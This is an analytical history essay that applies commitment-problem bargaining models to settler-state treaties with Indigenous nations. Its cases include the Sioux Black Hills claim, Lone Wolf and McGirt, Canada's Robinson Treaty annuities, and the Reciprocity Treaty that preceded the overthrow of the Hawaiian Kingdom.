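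This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails, or one side later breaks it, because a party cannot guarantee that it will keep its promises. The political scientist James Fearon used the idea in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) to explain why two sides may fight even when they agree about who is stronger and fully understand each other's aims.

### Fighting now or losing later

Suppose an Indigenous nation and a settler state are dividing a territory's income, which is worth 1 in each of two periods. The nation is growing weaker, so its probability of winning a war falls from q1 now to q2 later. A war now would settle who gets the income in both periods. A war in either period would cost the nation c.

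Fighting now gives the nation 2q1 − c on average. If it keeps the peace, the most the settlers can give it now is the whole of the first period's income, which is 1. In the second period they need to offer only what a war would then yield, q2 − c. The best the nation can hope for from peace is therefore 1 + q2 − c. The cost of war appears in both totals and cancels out, so the nation fights now if

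2q1 > 1 + q2

| Chance of winning now (q1) | Chance of winning later (q2) | Value of fighting now, before costs | Best value of peace, before costs | Nation's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | Fight now |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Keep the peace |

In the first row, both sides would prefer a lasting treaty to a war. If the nation received 0.7 in each period, it would get 1.4 in total, the settlers would get the 0.6 they could expect from a war, and neither side would suffer the losses of fighting. But in the second period the settlers could cut the nation's share to 0.2 or less, and it would have to accept. The nation expects this, so it attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

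In the second row, the nation will keep the peace if the settlers give it at least 0.9 of the first period's income. Later it gets at most 0.1. The nation is right to sign because war would have been worse, but it still loses nearly everything.

The example assumes that war costs the nation the same in both periods, that the nation values later income as much as present income, and that the settlers will later offer no more than it could then get by fighting. The nation would have less reason to fight now if it cared less about the future, or if it expected a court or a rival empire to hold the settlers to their word.

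Even if the settler officials in the example sincerely mean to keep the treaty they sign, other people will be in office when keeping it becomes burdensome. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons parties cannot commit themselves.

Powell also shows that war is likely only when the balance of power is about to shift far and fast. If a war would destroy a fifth of everything at stake, his formula implies that patient opponents will fight when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than 25 percentage points.

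The Powhatan attack on Virginia may have been a war of this kind. In March 1622, after eight years of peace and as tobacco farms spread along the James River, the Powhatans killed 347 colonists, at least a quarter of the colony. England sent more settlers, and the Powhatans lost the long war that followed. Their leader, Opechancanough, left no account of his reasons, so historians infer them from English records and the timing of the attack.

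### One cession at a time

Land is a source of power as well as income, so a nation that gives some up is weaker in the next negotiation. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the nation still gives up land without fighting, provided that each loss weakens it only gradually. The stronger side keeps making demands just small enough for the weaker side to prefer giving in.

Suppose a nation's chance of winning a war equals the share of its original territory that it still holds, and the winner gets all of that territory. A war would cost the nation a year's income from the whole original territory, and it values next year's income at 80 percent of this year's. The settlers can then demand 4 percent of the original territory every year, and the nation will do no worse by giving way than by fighting. After twenty years it holds a fifth of the original territory. A war would then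 cost as much as the nation could expect to win, so the settlers can demand the rest.

Many nations lost their land in roughly this way. The Creeks ceded land to the United States at least eight times between 1790 and 1832, and only the 1814 cession followed a war between them. Debt, bribery and unauthorised signatures also contributed, so the model is at most part of the explanation, but it shows that a nation could lose everything without making any foolish decisions.

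### The Black Hills

In 1866 the Lakota, or western Sioux, and their allies went to war over forts that the army had built along a road to the Montana gold fields. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States agreed to abandon the forts and created the Great Sioux Reservation, which covered all of present-day South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills. In exchange, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Sioux Nation*, the Sioux gave up their right to occupy land elsewhere, though they could still hunt on some of it.

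The United States pledged to set the reservation apart for the Sioux's "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". A treaty ceding any of it would be valid only if at least three-fourths of the adult Sioux men had signed. This rule should have prevented a sale like the one at New Echota, where twenty men signed for the Cherokees.

An army expedition reported gold in the Black Hills in 1874. Soldiers at first kept miners out, and in 1875 the Sioux refused the government's offer of $6 million for the hills. That November President Ulysses Grant decided the army would stop resisting the miners. He left the official ban in place and kept his decision secret, and thousands of miners moved in.

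The government then ordered the Lakota who were living and hunting off the reservation to report to its agencies by the end of January 1876, and sent the army against those who did not. In June, Lakota and Cheyenne fighters killed Lieutenant Colonel George Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn. It was one of the worst defeats the army suffered in any war with Indians, but the Lakota still lost the Black Hills.

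In August, Congress voted to stop feeding the Sioux unless they gave up the hills. Many of them now depended on government rations because the bison were disappearing. Commissioners brought an agreement to the reservation, and only about 10 percent of the adult men signed it, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). Congress made it law anyway in February 1877.

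The two-period example captures only part of this history because it holds the value of the territory constant. Between 1868 and 1877, the Lakota became weaker, and gold made the Black Hills far more valuable to Americans. Even if the balance of power had stayed the same, the gold would have given the United States more reason to break the treaty.

The three-fourths rule still gave the Sioux several more years on the land and a better price, because enough senators insisted on it. In 1882 commissioners tried to buy about half of the remaining reservation, but they collected too few signatures and the Senate refused to approve the deal. Another attempt, at 50 cents an acre, failed in 1888. The following year Congress raised the price to as much as $1.25, and a commission under General George Crook reported that more than three-fourths of the men had signed. Crook had assured the Sioux that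 signing would not affect their rations, but the government cut their beef within months.

### Congress frees itself from treaties

After Congress ended treaty-making in 1871, new agreements with Indian nations took effect as ordinary laws, which a majority in both houses could amend or repeal. The older treaties were still valid but little safer. Also in 1871, the Supreme Court ruled that a new federal tax on tobacco applied to a Cherokee factory despite an exemption in an 1866 treaty.

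The Kiowas and Comanches obtained a three-fourths rule of their own in the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867. In 1892 government commissioners negotiated an agreement to divide their reservation in what is now Oklahoma into family plots and sell the rest to settlers. The commissioners did not get enough signatures even with forgeries, according to the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains entry *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*. Congress approved a modified version of the agreement in 1900. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the secretary of the interior to stop it. The government opened the land to settlers in 1901, while the case was still in the courts.

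The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) that the three-fourths rule could not limit Congress's authority over Indian land. It called Indians wards of the government and reasoned that Congress might have to act in an emergency without waiting for a tribe's consent, though there was no emergency on the Kiowa reservation. The court also refused to examine Congress's motives, so the Kiowas could not get a judge to consider how the commissioners had obtained the signatures.

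Kiowa landholdings fell by more than 90 percent between 1887 and 1934, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (2025). In 1955 the Kiowas, Comanches and Plains Apaches won $2 million for land that the United States had taken illegally.

Under American law, Congress can override treaties with foreign countries as well as those with Indian nations. But if it breaks a trade treaty with France, France can raise its own tariffs again. Indian nations had usually ceded their land at the start, while the United States owed them payments, protection and restraint over decades. When the United States stopped honoring those obligations, they had nothing comparable to take back.

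### A hundred years for the Black Hills

The Sioux could not sue the United States over the Black Hills until 1920, when Congress passed a law allowing it. They filed their claim in 1923 and lost in 1942. After Congress created a special commission for Indian claims in 1946, the Sioux tried again. By 1975 a court had ruled that the 1942 decision barred their main claim, although the judges doubted that American history contained a worse case of dishonourable dealing. In 1978 Congress passed another law so that the courts could hear the claim afresh.

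In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled for the Sioux by eight votes to one. It held that Congress could treat taking tribal land as managing the tribe's property only if it made a good-faith effort to give the tribe the land's full value. Rations for people whose hunting grounds it had taken did not count as payment for the land. The government therefore owed compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids taking private property without paying for it. Justice William Rehnquist dissented because he thought Congress had no power to reopen a case that the courts had already decided.

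The ruling left Congress with the power to take the land despite the treaty and required only that the United States pay for it. The courts put the land's 1877 value at $17.1 million and added 5 percent simple interest, which brought the award to about $105 million.

At 5 percent compound interest, the $105 million award in 1980 would have been about $2.6 billion. Someone who could invest at 5 percent in 1877 would have needed only about $690,000, or 4 percent of the value of the land, to have $105 million by 1980. So even if the Sioux in 1877 had been certain that their descendants would win, the prospect would have been worth very little to them.

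The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the Black Hills back. In the 1980s Senator Bill Bradley proposed returning about 1.3 million acres of federal land there, but Congress did not pass his bill. Weaver's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* puts the unclaimed award at more than $2 billion and notes that the Sioux, among the poorest people in the country, still refuse it.

### The Creek reservation in Oklahoma

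After removing the Creeks from Alabama in the 1830s, the United States promised them a permanent home in what is now eastern Oklahoma. Around 1900 Congress weakened the Creek government and divided the land among individual Creeks, many of whom soon lost their plots. Oklahoma became a state in 1907 and for more than a century prosecuted crimes on that land as if the reservation no longer existed.

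In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Creek reservation still existed. Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole man, of sexually abusing a child. He argued that only the federal government could try him, because the crime took place on a reservation. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed, writing, "If Congress wishes to withdraw its promises, it must say so." Congress had broken many promises to the Creeks, but it had never passed a law ending the reservation.

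Oklahoma courts soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokees, Choctaws, Chickasaws and other nations, so reservations again covered most of eastern Oklahoma, including much of Tulsa. The decision concerned the right to govern and did not affect property ownership, so people who owned houses in Tulsa kept them.

The Creeks won five to four because of an omission by Congress. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who voted with the majority, died two months later. In 2022 a new majority ruled, also five to four, that Oklahoma could prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians on reservations. In July 2025 Oklahoma's supreme court ruled that the state could tax the income of a Creek citizen who lived and worked on the Creek reservation.

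### An annuity frozen since 1875

In 1850 the Anishinaabe peoples north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded their territories to the British Crown in the two Robinson Treaties, in return for a perpetual annuity. In an unusual clause, the Crown promised to raise the annuity if the land produced enough revenue for it to do so without losing money. Increases beyond £1 ($4) a person were at the Crown's discretion.

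The annuity reached $4 in 1875 and stayed there, while mines, forests and railways made the territory very valuable. The First Nations around Lake Superior sued in 2001 and those around Lake Huron in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), neither Canada nor Ontario disputed that they had long been breaking the treaties.

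The court ruled unanimously that the Crown had to consider from time to time whether it could afford an increase, and to use its discretion liberally and justly. The court rejected the trial judge's view that the Anishinaabe were entitled to a "fair share" of the revenue. The Huron nations had already settled for $10 billion. The court gave the Crown six months to negotiate with the Superior nations or, failing that, to decide for itself what it owed them.

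Early in the negotiations, the First Nations wanted to agree on how to calculate the compensation, according to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). Government negotiators declined because this would limit their ministers' discretion. Canada and Ontario offered $1.5 billion each in December 2024, and the First Nations asked for $35.7 billion. In January 2025 the two governments set the compensation at $3.6 billion.

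The First Nations asked Justice Patricia Hennessy to review that amount. In February 2026 she called their frustration with the talks understandable but ruled that $3.6 billion was within "the range of honourable results", so she would not change it. The amount was about a tenth of what the First Nations had asked for in the talks. Although the Crown had broken its promise for nearly 150 years, it was still able to set the compensation, subject to a judge's approval.

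Most First Nations with treaties have a harder case because their annuities are fixed sums with no provision for an increase. At 2 percent inflation, $5 in 2026 buys what about 40 cents bought in 1899, when First Nations in northern Alberta signed Treaty 8. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation sued over its $5 annuity in July 2026. Its chief, Allan Adam, argues that the signers expected the payments to keep their value (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity*). A similar trial over Treaty 1 ended in February 2026. According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), annuities will stay the same for now, and the government's next steps will depend on court decisions.

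Canada is also still settling claims for land it promised and never set aside. In October 2026 Shoal Lake No. 40 First Nation agreed to accept $17.45 million for seven islands it was owed under Treaty 3 of 1873. It filed the claim in 1991, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Shoal Lake No. 40 First Nation, Ottawa reach $17.45-M treaty settlement* (2026). Even a modern agreement to fix old breaches can go unfulfilled. *‘This is not reconciliation,’ judge says, scolding Canada for dragging feet* (Shebahkeget, 2026) reports that a federal judge found Canada had continued to "shirk its responsibilities" under an agreement with Manitoba First Nations about missing treaty land.

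### Places without treaties

Comparing British Columbia with treaty areas elsewhere in Canada suggests that treaties were worth something. The colony made fourteen small land purchases on Vancouver Island in the 1850s, and Treaty 8 later covered the northeast, but First Nations in most of the province never signed a treaty. In the 1860s colonial officials began limiting reserves there to about ten acres a family, while Treaty 3 promised up to 640 acres for a family of five.

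The difference is large, but treaties were not its only cause. Much of British Columbia is mountainous, and many of its peoples lived mainly by fishing, which gave officials an excuse for small reserves. On the prairies, Canada wanted to avoid wars like those the United States was fighting, and the threat of war could have produced both the treaties and the larger reserves.

In Australia, Britain recognised no Aboriginal ownership of land. When the settler John Batman claimed in 1835 to have bought the area around present-day Melbourne from its Aboriginal owners, the governor declared the purchase void on the grounds that the land already belonged to the Crown. Colonists therefore took land without paying even the low prices that the United States paid, and Aboriginal peoples had no signed promise to bring to court later.

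The High Court of Australia recognised native title in the *Mabo* case of 1992. Claimants had to show that they had kept up their traditional connection with the land, and that the Crown had not ended their rights by granting the land to someone else. Both conditions favoured claimants in remote regions, where few colonists had wanted the land. The Yorta Yorta, whose country lies in the farming districts along the Murray River, lost their claim in 2002 because the courts found that colonisation had broken the connection. A treaty might have protected them from that argument, since a people with a treaty does not usually have to prove that it has kept its customs.

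On the other hand, not having a treaty could also help a nation, because it had not signed away its land. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada declared that the Tsilhqot'in people of British Columbia, who had never signed a treaty, held title to more than 1,700 square kilometres, including the right to decide how to use it. The Anishinaabe won only money in *Restoule*, because their treaties had ceded the land. Six of the twelve First Nations in the Lake Superior case maintain that they never gave up their title, so being outside the treaty may prove more valuable for them.

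In August 2025 a judge in British Columbia went further than the Tsilhqot'in decision and found that the Cowichan held title to part of the city of Richmond, near Vancouver, including some privately owned land. Governments and other parties appealed. Treaties seem to have helped nations most in the first decades, when they brought reserves and payments that nations without treaties did not get. A century later, a treaty's written promises could still help a nation, but the treaty's cession of land could limit what that nation could claim.

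### What changed inside the stronger societies

Settler states began to uphold old treaty promises because their own laws and politics changed. Indigenous nations had no more military power by then than when governments had broken those promises.

For long periods, the law made it hard for Indigenous nations to bring claims over treaties and land. From 1863 to 1946, an Indian nation generally needed its own act of Congress to sue the United States over a treaty. From 1927 to 1951, Canada made it an offence to raise money for an Indian land claim without the government's permission. New Zealand did not set up the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori treaty claims, until 1975. Native Americans also lacked a secure vote for much of this period, and until 1960 most First Nations people had to give up their legal status as Indians to vote in Canadian federal elections.

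Judges also had to extend settlers' existing protections to Indigenous peoples. The Fifth Amendment was almost a century old when Congress took the Black Hills, and the Sioux did not benefit from it for another century. Australia's constitution has required the federal government to pay "just terms" for property since 1901. In March 2025, in a case the Gumatj clan brought over a bauxite mine, the High Court held that this requirement also covered native title in the Northern Territory. A settler state has strong reasons to keep courts that enforce property rights, because its citizens and investors rely on them. Once judges agree that Indigenous land is property, such courts are therefore a more durable protection than a promise made to Indigenous peoples alone.

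None of this would have helped a nation that had ceased to exist or had given up its claim. The Sioux hired lawyers for generations, and the Anishinaabe preserved their own account of what the Crown had promised in 1850. In Canada, Indigenous organisations campaigned to have treaty rights written into the constitution of 1982. Parliament can now override those rights only if it can justify doing so to a court, a kind of protection the Lakota lacked in 1877.

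A less flattering explanation is that promises became enforceable once they no longer threatened settlers' hold on the land. The Sioux award and the *Restoule* compensation fit this explanation because neither changed who held the land. *McGirt* and the Cowichan decision fit it less well, and both met strong resistance. It also cannot explain the timing by itself, since the United States had held the Black Hills securely for decades before the Sioux award in 1980.

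Governments can still unilaterally revoke promises to Indigenous peoples, including recent ones. The Australian state of Queensland passed a law in 2023 to prepare for treaties with its Indigenous peoples, and a new government repealed it in November 2024, a month after winning an election. In the United States, Congress still has the power to override treaties that the Supreme Court described in *Lone Wolf*, and could end the Creek reservation with one clearly worded law.

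## The fall of the Hawaiian Kingdom

The Kingdom of Hawaii had most of the protections that other Indigenous nations lacked. One government ruled all the islands from 1810, so no minority could sell the country by claiming to speak for it. The kingdom adopted a written constitution in 1840, and most Hawaiians could read and write. According to the Library of Congress' *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1894. Appendix 2*, the United States recognised Hawaii's independence in 1842. Britain and France did so in 1843. In its 1849 treaty with the United States, Hawaii opened its ports to American mail steamers, and the two countries promised each other perpetual peace.

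Hawaii also exported $13 million worth of goods in 1890, about ten times as much per person as the United States did in that decade. In January 1893 a small group of residents overthrew the monarchy while American troops stood nearby. The United States annexed the islands in 1898.

International recognition had helped the kingdom before. In February 1843 a British naval captain forced the king to hand over the islands, and Britain gave them back that July. In 1868, as *How Hawai'i Evaded Annexation in 1868* recounts, the kingdom complained to Washington that the commander of an American warship was stirring up opposition to its government, and it remained independent.

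### Population and land

Trade began soon after Captain James Cook's ships arrived in 1778. La Croix's *Economic History of Hawaii* describes how chiefs competed to cut sandalwood for the Chinese market. So many people left their fields to cut it that famine followed, and the sandalwood soon ran out. Whalers then came for food and repairs, and in the 1850s more than 500 of their ships arrived each year. They needed harbours but very little land.

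Foreign diseases killed Hawaiians throughout this period. Estimates of the population in 1778 range from 110,000 to a million, so nobody knows how large the early losses were. Later censuses are more reliable.

| Year | Total population | Native Hawaiians | Native Hawaiian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 73,137 | 71,019 | 97% |
| 1872 | 56,897 | 51,531 | 91% |
| 1890 | 89,990 | 40,622 | 45% |
| 1900 | 154,001 | 39,656 | 26% |

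In 1848 the king and chiefs divided the land, which chiefs had previously held only for as long as the king allowed. The government and the chiefs each ended up with about 1.5 million acres, and the king with 900,000. Commoners, the great majority of the people, got less than 40,000 acres, or about 1 percent of the land. An 1850 law let foreigners own land outright.

La Croix and a colleague have argued that the division happened because land was becoming valuable for sugar and investors wanted secure titles. Stuart Banner has suggested that the chiefs wanted it as protection, because they expected a foreign power to take the islands eventually and hoped it would respect private property even if it abolished their government. The protection worked for some estates. Kamehameha Schools, which a Hawaiian princess founded in her will, still owns about 360,000 acres.

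Most chiefs lost their land. In his 1893 report on the overthrow, *Mr. Blount to Mr. Gresham*, James Blount traced the large white-owned estates to debts that chiefs owed white residents. The Library of Congress states that foreigners owned 90 percent of the land by the 1890s. This can only be true of private land, because the government and the crown still held about 1.8 million acres, more than two-fifths of the kingdom's land.

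### The Reciprocity Treaty

Hawaii's planters sold most of their sugar in the United States, where they paid a tariff of 20 to 42 percent from 1850 to 1870. When the legislature chose a new monarch in 1874, sugar interests backed David Kalakaua against Queen Emma, who favoured Britain. One of Kalakaua's later opponents told Blount that they had seen "no hope" of a trade treaty with the United States under Emma.

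Kalakaua got the treaty in 1875. The treaty, whose text is in Peirce's *Mr. Peirce to Mr. Fish*, let Hawaiian sugar and other crops into the United States free of duty, and most American goods into Hawaii on the same terms. Hawaii also promised that, while the treaty lasted, it would not lease any harbour or territory to another power or give any other country the same tariff privileges. The United States made no matching promise. After seven years, either side could end the treaty with a year's notice.

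The harbour clause worked somewhat like the rule that allowed only one lawful buyer for Indian land. Hawaii could still refuse the United States a naval base, but it could no longer offer one to Britain in the hope of better terms.

Henry A. P. Carter, one of the two men who signed the treaty for Hawaii, was a partner in a sugar firm. *Sugar and Paradise* (2024), a chapter of Miles Evers and Eric Grynaviski's book on American expansion in the Pacific, presents him as one of the entrepreneurs whose lobbying brought about the treaty. Carter was a skilled negotiator who fully understood the agreement, but he also had a personal stake in getting it signed.

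According to Blount, sugar exports rose from 26 million pounds in 1876 to 213 million in 1887, and total exports rose from $2.0 million to $9.4 million. In a chapter that Econlib reproduces as *Hawaii*, the economist Frank Taussig wrote that nobody had expected the treaty to have such large effects.

Hawaii depended on American buyers even before the treaty. In 1876 about 21 million pounds of its sugar, or four-fifths, went to the United States. But losing that market would have cost the kingdom far more in 1887 than in 1876.

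Native Hawaiians supplied little of the labour for the boom, making up only 2,136 of the 14,439 plantation workers in 1885. Nearly 40,000 immigrants arrived between 1876 and 1887, mostly from China and Portugal. Courts enforced the plantation workers' contracts with fines and prison. The government paid about $1.03 million towards bringing workers in, and the planters paid $570,000. Hawaiian taxpayers therefore subsidised an industry whose profits went mainly to white landowners. Blount thought the newcomers had also pushed down wages.

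### Why the second treaty cost more than the first

*The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade and the Overthrow of the Hawaiian Kingdom* (La Croix and Grandy, 1997) argues that the treaty weakened Hawaii's bargaining position by working as intended. Planters built mills and irrigation systems that were profitable only if their sugar entered the United States duty-free. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1883, they could not recover what they had invested.

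Suppose planters can spend 100 on a mill that will earn 150 with the treaty and 40 without it. Before they build, the treaty is worth 50 to them, because without it they would not build. Once the mill is built, losing the treaty would cost them 110. The United States can then demand more than twice as much for the renewal as for the original treaty, while offering the same terms.

The United States had much less to lose. As Somerville notes in summarizing La Croix and Grandy's argument, Hawaii bought a negligible share of American exports. Ending the treaty would have hurt some Californian merchants and refiners, but it would hardly have affected the American economy as a whole.

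In December 1884, the two governments agreed to renew their reciprocity treaty, but the US Senate added an article giving the United States the exclusive right to enter Pearl Harbor and to keep a coaling and repair station there (quoted in University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, *December 6, 1885*). Kalakaua opposed the addition.

The planters' interests differed from those of the rest of the kingdom. In the example, suppose that giving up the harbour would cost everyone else 150. The country should refuse, because it would lose 150 to save 110. The planters would still want to accept, because they would save the 110 and other people would lose the 150. They would even have reason to spend money on changing the government.

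### The constitution of 1887

In July 1887 a secret league of mostly white residents forced Kalakaua to accept a new cabinet, which then gave him a new constitution to sign. The league had brought in guns from San Francisco, and its supporters led the Honolulu Rifles, a volunteer company that was legally part of the kingdom's forces. The governor called out the company to keep order, and afterwards the adjutant-general had to send its commander a letter of thanks. "It is a little funny to thank a man who kicked you out," the adjutant-general told the chief justice, Albert Judd.

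Judd told Blount that nobody had considered asking voters to approve the new constitution, because "it was considered a revolution". Its main changes were:

- The king could no longer dismiss his ministers without a vote of the legislature.
- Voters would elect the 24 nobles, whom the king had previously appointed. Only men with $3,000 of property or an income of $600 could vote for them, and by Blount's estimate this gave white voters three-quarters of the vote.
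- Americans and Europeans could vote without becoming Hawaiian subjects. People of Asian descent could not vote at all.

The nobles sat with 24 representatives chosen by a wider electorate. If white voters elected all the nobles, they needed just one representative to control the legislature. Portuguese plantation workers could also vote, although most could not read and very few had become Hawaiian subjects. Blount reports that overseers took them from the cane fields to the polls, where they voted as the plantation manager wished. According to Judd, the purpose of letting them vote was to balance the Native Hawaiian vote.

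The king's opponents had real complaints. Judd said Kalakaua had taken a $71,000 bribe for an opium licence, and the government had spent heavily on a failed attempt to form a union with Samoa. Blount replied that in an American state, voters would have dealt with such conduct at the next election.

A new legislature met that autumn. In October, within four months of losing control of his cabinet, Kalakaua gave in and signed the treaty extension that granted the United States Pearl Harbor for as long as the treaty lasted.

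### The McKinley Tariff

In 1890 the US Congress removed the tariff on raw sugar from every country and began paying American growers two cents for each pound they produced. Hawaiian sugar still entered duty-free, but Cuban sugar now did too, so Hawaii lost its advantage. Hawaii's exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892.

La Croix and Grandy call the tariff an opportunistic act by the United States. But Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, found that Hawaii hardly came up in the debate over it. William McKinley, then a congressman, had promised western voters cheaper sugar, and Secretary of State James Blaine wanted to use access to the American market to win concessions from Latin America.

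Castle's evidence makes it unlikely that Congress meant to harm Hawaii, but it does not refute most of La Croix and Grandy's argument. A country with only one important customer can suffer badly from a decision the customer makes for other reasons. Hawaii had given up a naval station to keep its tariff advantage, and three years later Congress removed the advantage without breaking the treaty, which did not require the United States to tax other countries' sugar.

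In 1891 Blaine tried to take advantage of the result by offering Hawaii a bounty equal to the one American growers received. In return he wanted a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor, the right to land troops to restore order, and a promise that Hawaii would make no treaty without first informing the United States. Castle writes that Liliuokalani, who had succeeded her brother Kalakaua that January, rejected every term.

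Annexation was another way for the planters to get the bounty. At two cents a pound, it would have come to about $4.5 million on the 224.5 million pounds of sugar that Hawaii sent to the United States in 1890. That was equal to over a third of the value of all Hawaii's exports. According to Castle, many planters and businessmen who had opposed annexation came to support it.

### The overthrow

Many Hawaiians petitioned for a new constitution, and on Saturday 14 January 1893 the queen tried to proclaim one. It would have allowed only subjects of the kingdom to vote and restored the monarch's power to appoint the nobles. Her ministers refused to sign. On Monday she promised publicly to change the constitution only by legal means.

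By then, thirteen men had formed a Committee of Safety to remove the queen. John Stevens, the American minister in Honolulu, had agreed to recognise their government once they occupied the main government building. On Monday afternoon about 160 sailors and marines from the USS *Boston* landed and took up a position across a narrow street from that building.

On Tuesday afternoon the committee members walked there in small groups to avoid arrest and read out a proclamation ending the monarchy. About fifteen armed supporters had arrived by the time they finished reading. The queen had 546 men and 14 pieces of artillery within half a mile.

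Stevens recognised the new government that day. The queen yielded her authority under protest to "the superior force of the United States" rather than to the committee. She expected Washington to restore her once it knew the facts, as London had restored the king in 1843.

### The Blount and Morgan reports

President Benjamin Harrison sent the Senate a treaty of annexation in February, about a month after the troops landed. Grover Cleveland, who succeeded him in March, withdrew it and sent Blount to investigate. In his message to Congress of 18 December 1893, Cleveland objected to the "extraordinary haste" of the affair and to the lack of any sign that Hawaiians had approved the new government.

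In a passage of his report that the University of Hawaii reproduces, Blount concluded that the leaders of the overthrow would not have acted without a promise of protection from Stevens, the American minister.

The Senate's foreign relations committee reached a different conclusion in February 1894. In *Report from the Committee on Foreign Relations*, Senator John Morgan argued that the queen had in effect abdicated by announcing that she would replace the constitution she had sworn to uphold. He compared her to James II, whom the English Parliament treated as having abdicated in 1688. In his view, this left Hawaii without an effective government, so the United States could lawfully land troops to protect its citizens. The committee cleared Stevens and the ship's captain, though four of its nine members thought Stevens had acted wrongly.

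Neither investigator was neutral. Blount worked for a president who doubted the treaty, and Morgan had long wanted to annex Hawaii. Morgan's witnesses mostly testified under oath, and Krischel (2006) considers this a reason to take Morgan's report more seriously in *Morgan Report is public at long last*. But they testified mainly in Washington, while Blount spent months in Honolulu.

Morgan's argument about abdication is weak. James II had fled the country, but the queen was in her palace with her ministers in office and her troops under arms. If breaking with a constitution ended a ruler's authority, it is hard to see why the constitution of 1887 was binding, since its supporters had imposed it by force. Morgan also relied on the claim that nobody had protested against the landing, but Blount reports that the foreign minister and the island's governor both did.

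Blount's conclusion fits the numbers of armed men on each side. A few dozen volunteers could hardly have held the building against the queen's forces, but she could not attack them without risking a battle with the United States. Without that risk, the committee might still have raised more supporters, or the queen might have given in anyway to avoid bloodshed.

### Petitions, annexation and apology

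Cleveland asked the new government to restore the queen, but it refused, and he was unwilling to use force. Its leaders declared a republic in 1894 and put down a royalist revolt in January 1895. In 1897 President William McKinley, whose tariff had helped bring on the crisis, signed a second annexation treaty with the republic.

Native Hawaiians collected 21,269 signatures against the annexation treaty in less than a month. This was more than half the number of Native Hawaiians in the islands, according to the National Archives' *The 1897 Petition Against the Annexation of Hawaii*. Kamehameha Schools' *Oiwi leadership and aloha aina responses to overthrow of Liliuokalani* adds that some children and non-Hawaiian citizens also signed, so the true proportion of Native Hawaiians who signed was a little lower. Four delegates took the 556 pages to Washington and met senators one by one. By late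 February 1898, only 46 senators supported the treaty, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

In April the United States went to war with Spain and was soon fighting in the Philippines. Supporters of annexation then proposed an ordinary joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house. McKinley signed it on 7 July. The petitioners had used the American constitution's rules successfully, but Congress avoided those rules by choosing a different procedure. The United States also took over the crown and government lands without paying for them.

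In 1993 Congress apologised to Native Hawaiians for the part American officials had played in the overthrow. The Apology Resolution acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claims to sovereignty, but stated that it did not settle any claim against the United States. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the apology did not stop the state of Hawaii from selling former crown and government land.

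### How much of this the treaty explains

La Croix and Grandy conclude that the Reciprocity Treaty "contributed significantly" to the overthrow. According to Fazzino's review, La Croix went further in the 2019 book *Hawai‘i*, arguing that the treaty ultimately led to annexation. The evidence is strongest for 1887, when the planters and the king clashed directly because the planters needed the American market and the king refused to give up Pearl Harbor.

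The link to the 1893 overthrow is less certain because the sugar planters disagreed about annexation. It might have brought them the American sugar bounty, but American law would also end the labour contracts that bound workers to their plantations, as it did in 1900. Claus Spreckels, the most powerful sugar magnate in Hawaii, opposed the new government. Several of the men who planned the overthrow were lawyers and merchants, and Blount thought they acted mainly because they had just lost control of the cabinet. But their businesses also depended on sugar, so the fall in exports gave them more to fear from a government they did not control.

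The American tariff of 1894 ended the bounty and restored Hawaii's advantage, yet the republic kept seeking annexation. This suggests that its leaders wanted more than an escape from the depression. They may also have learned in 1890 that Congress could remove the advantage again at any time. Annexation would make their access to the American market permanent, because no state or territory pays a tariff to sell to the rest of the country.

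Economic interest does not explain who could vote under the constitution of 1887. Chinese merchants who had bought plantations gained from duty-free sugar just as white planters did, but the constitution denied them the vote because of their race. Andrade's *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy* describes class and racial hostility growing during Kalakaua's reign. These divisions were not absolute, since many white workers in Honolulu voted against the planters' party in 1890 and helped remove its cabinet. Still, without racial prejudice, rich planters might have tried to share power with Hawaiian leaders instead of taking it from them.

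Military strategy explains the annexation of Hawaii in 1898 better than it explains the overthrow of the monarchy in 1893. ADST's *Pacific Gibraltar* summarises the historian William Michael Morgan's account of a crisis in 1897, when Japan was pressing Hawaii to let Japanese workers vote. The United States feared that Japan would intervene, so it drew up its first plans for a war with Japan and signed the annexation treaty as a warning. In the 1898 debate, supporters of annexation called the islands "the key to the Pacific", according to *Remembering Annexation*.

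Evers and Grynaviski (2024), in *The Price of Empire*, reply that few American officials cared much about Pacific islands before the late 1890s, and that Congress refused to pay for developing their harbours. In their view, businessmen created the American interest in these islands, then asked Washington to protect it. Hawaii fits this account quite well. The United States obtained Pearl Harbor in 1887 but built no naval station there until after annexation. Cleveland also declined to annex Hawaii in 1893, when its location was as useful as it was five years later.

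Hawaii might have lost its independence even without the treaty. Its king negotiated annexation with the United States in 1854 but died before signing anything. Britain annexed Fiji in 1874 and France annexed Tahiti in 1880, though neither place had a sugar trade with the United States comparable to Hawaii's. The treaty therefore explains when and how the kingdom fell better than why a small country with a good harbour was in danger.

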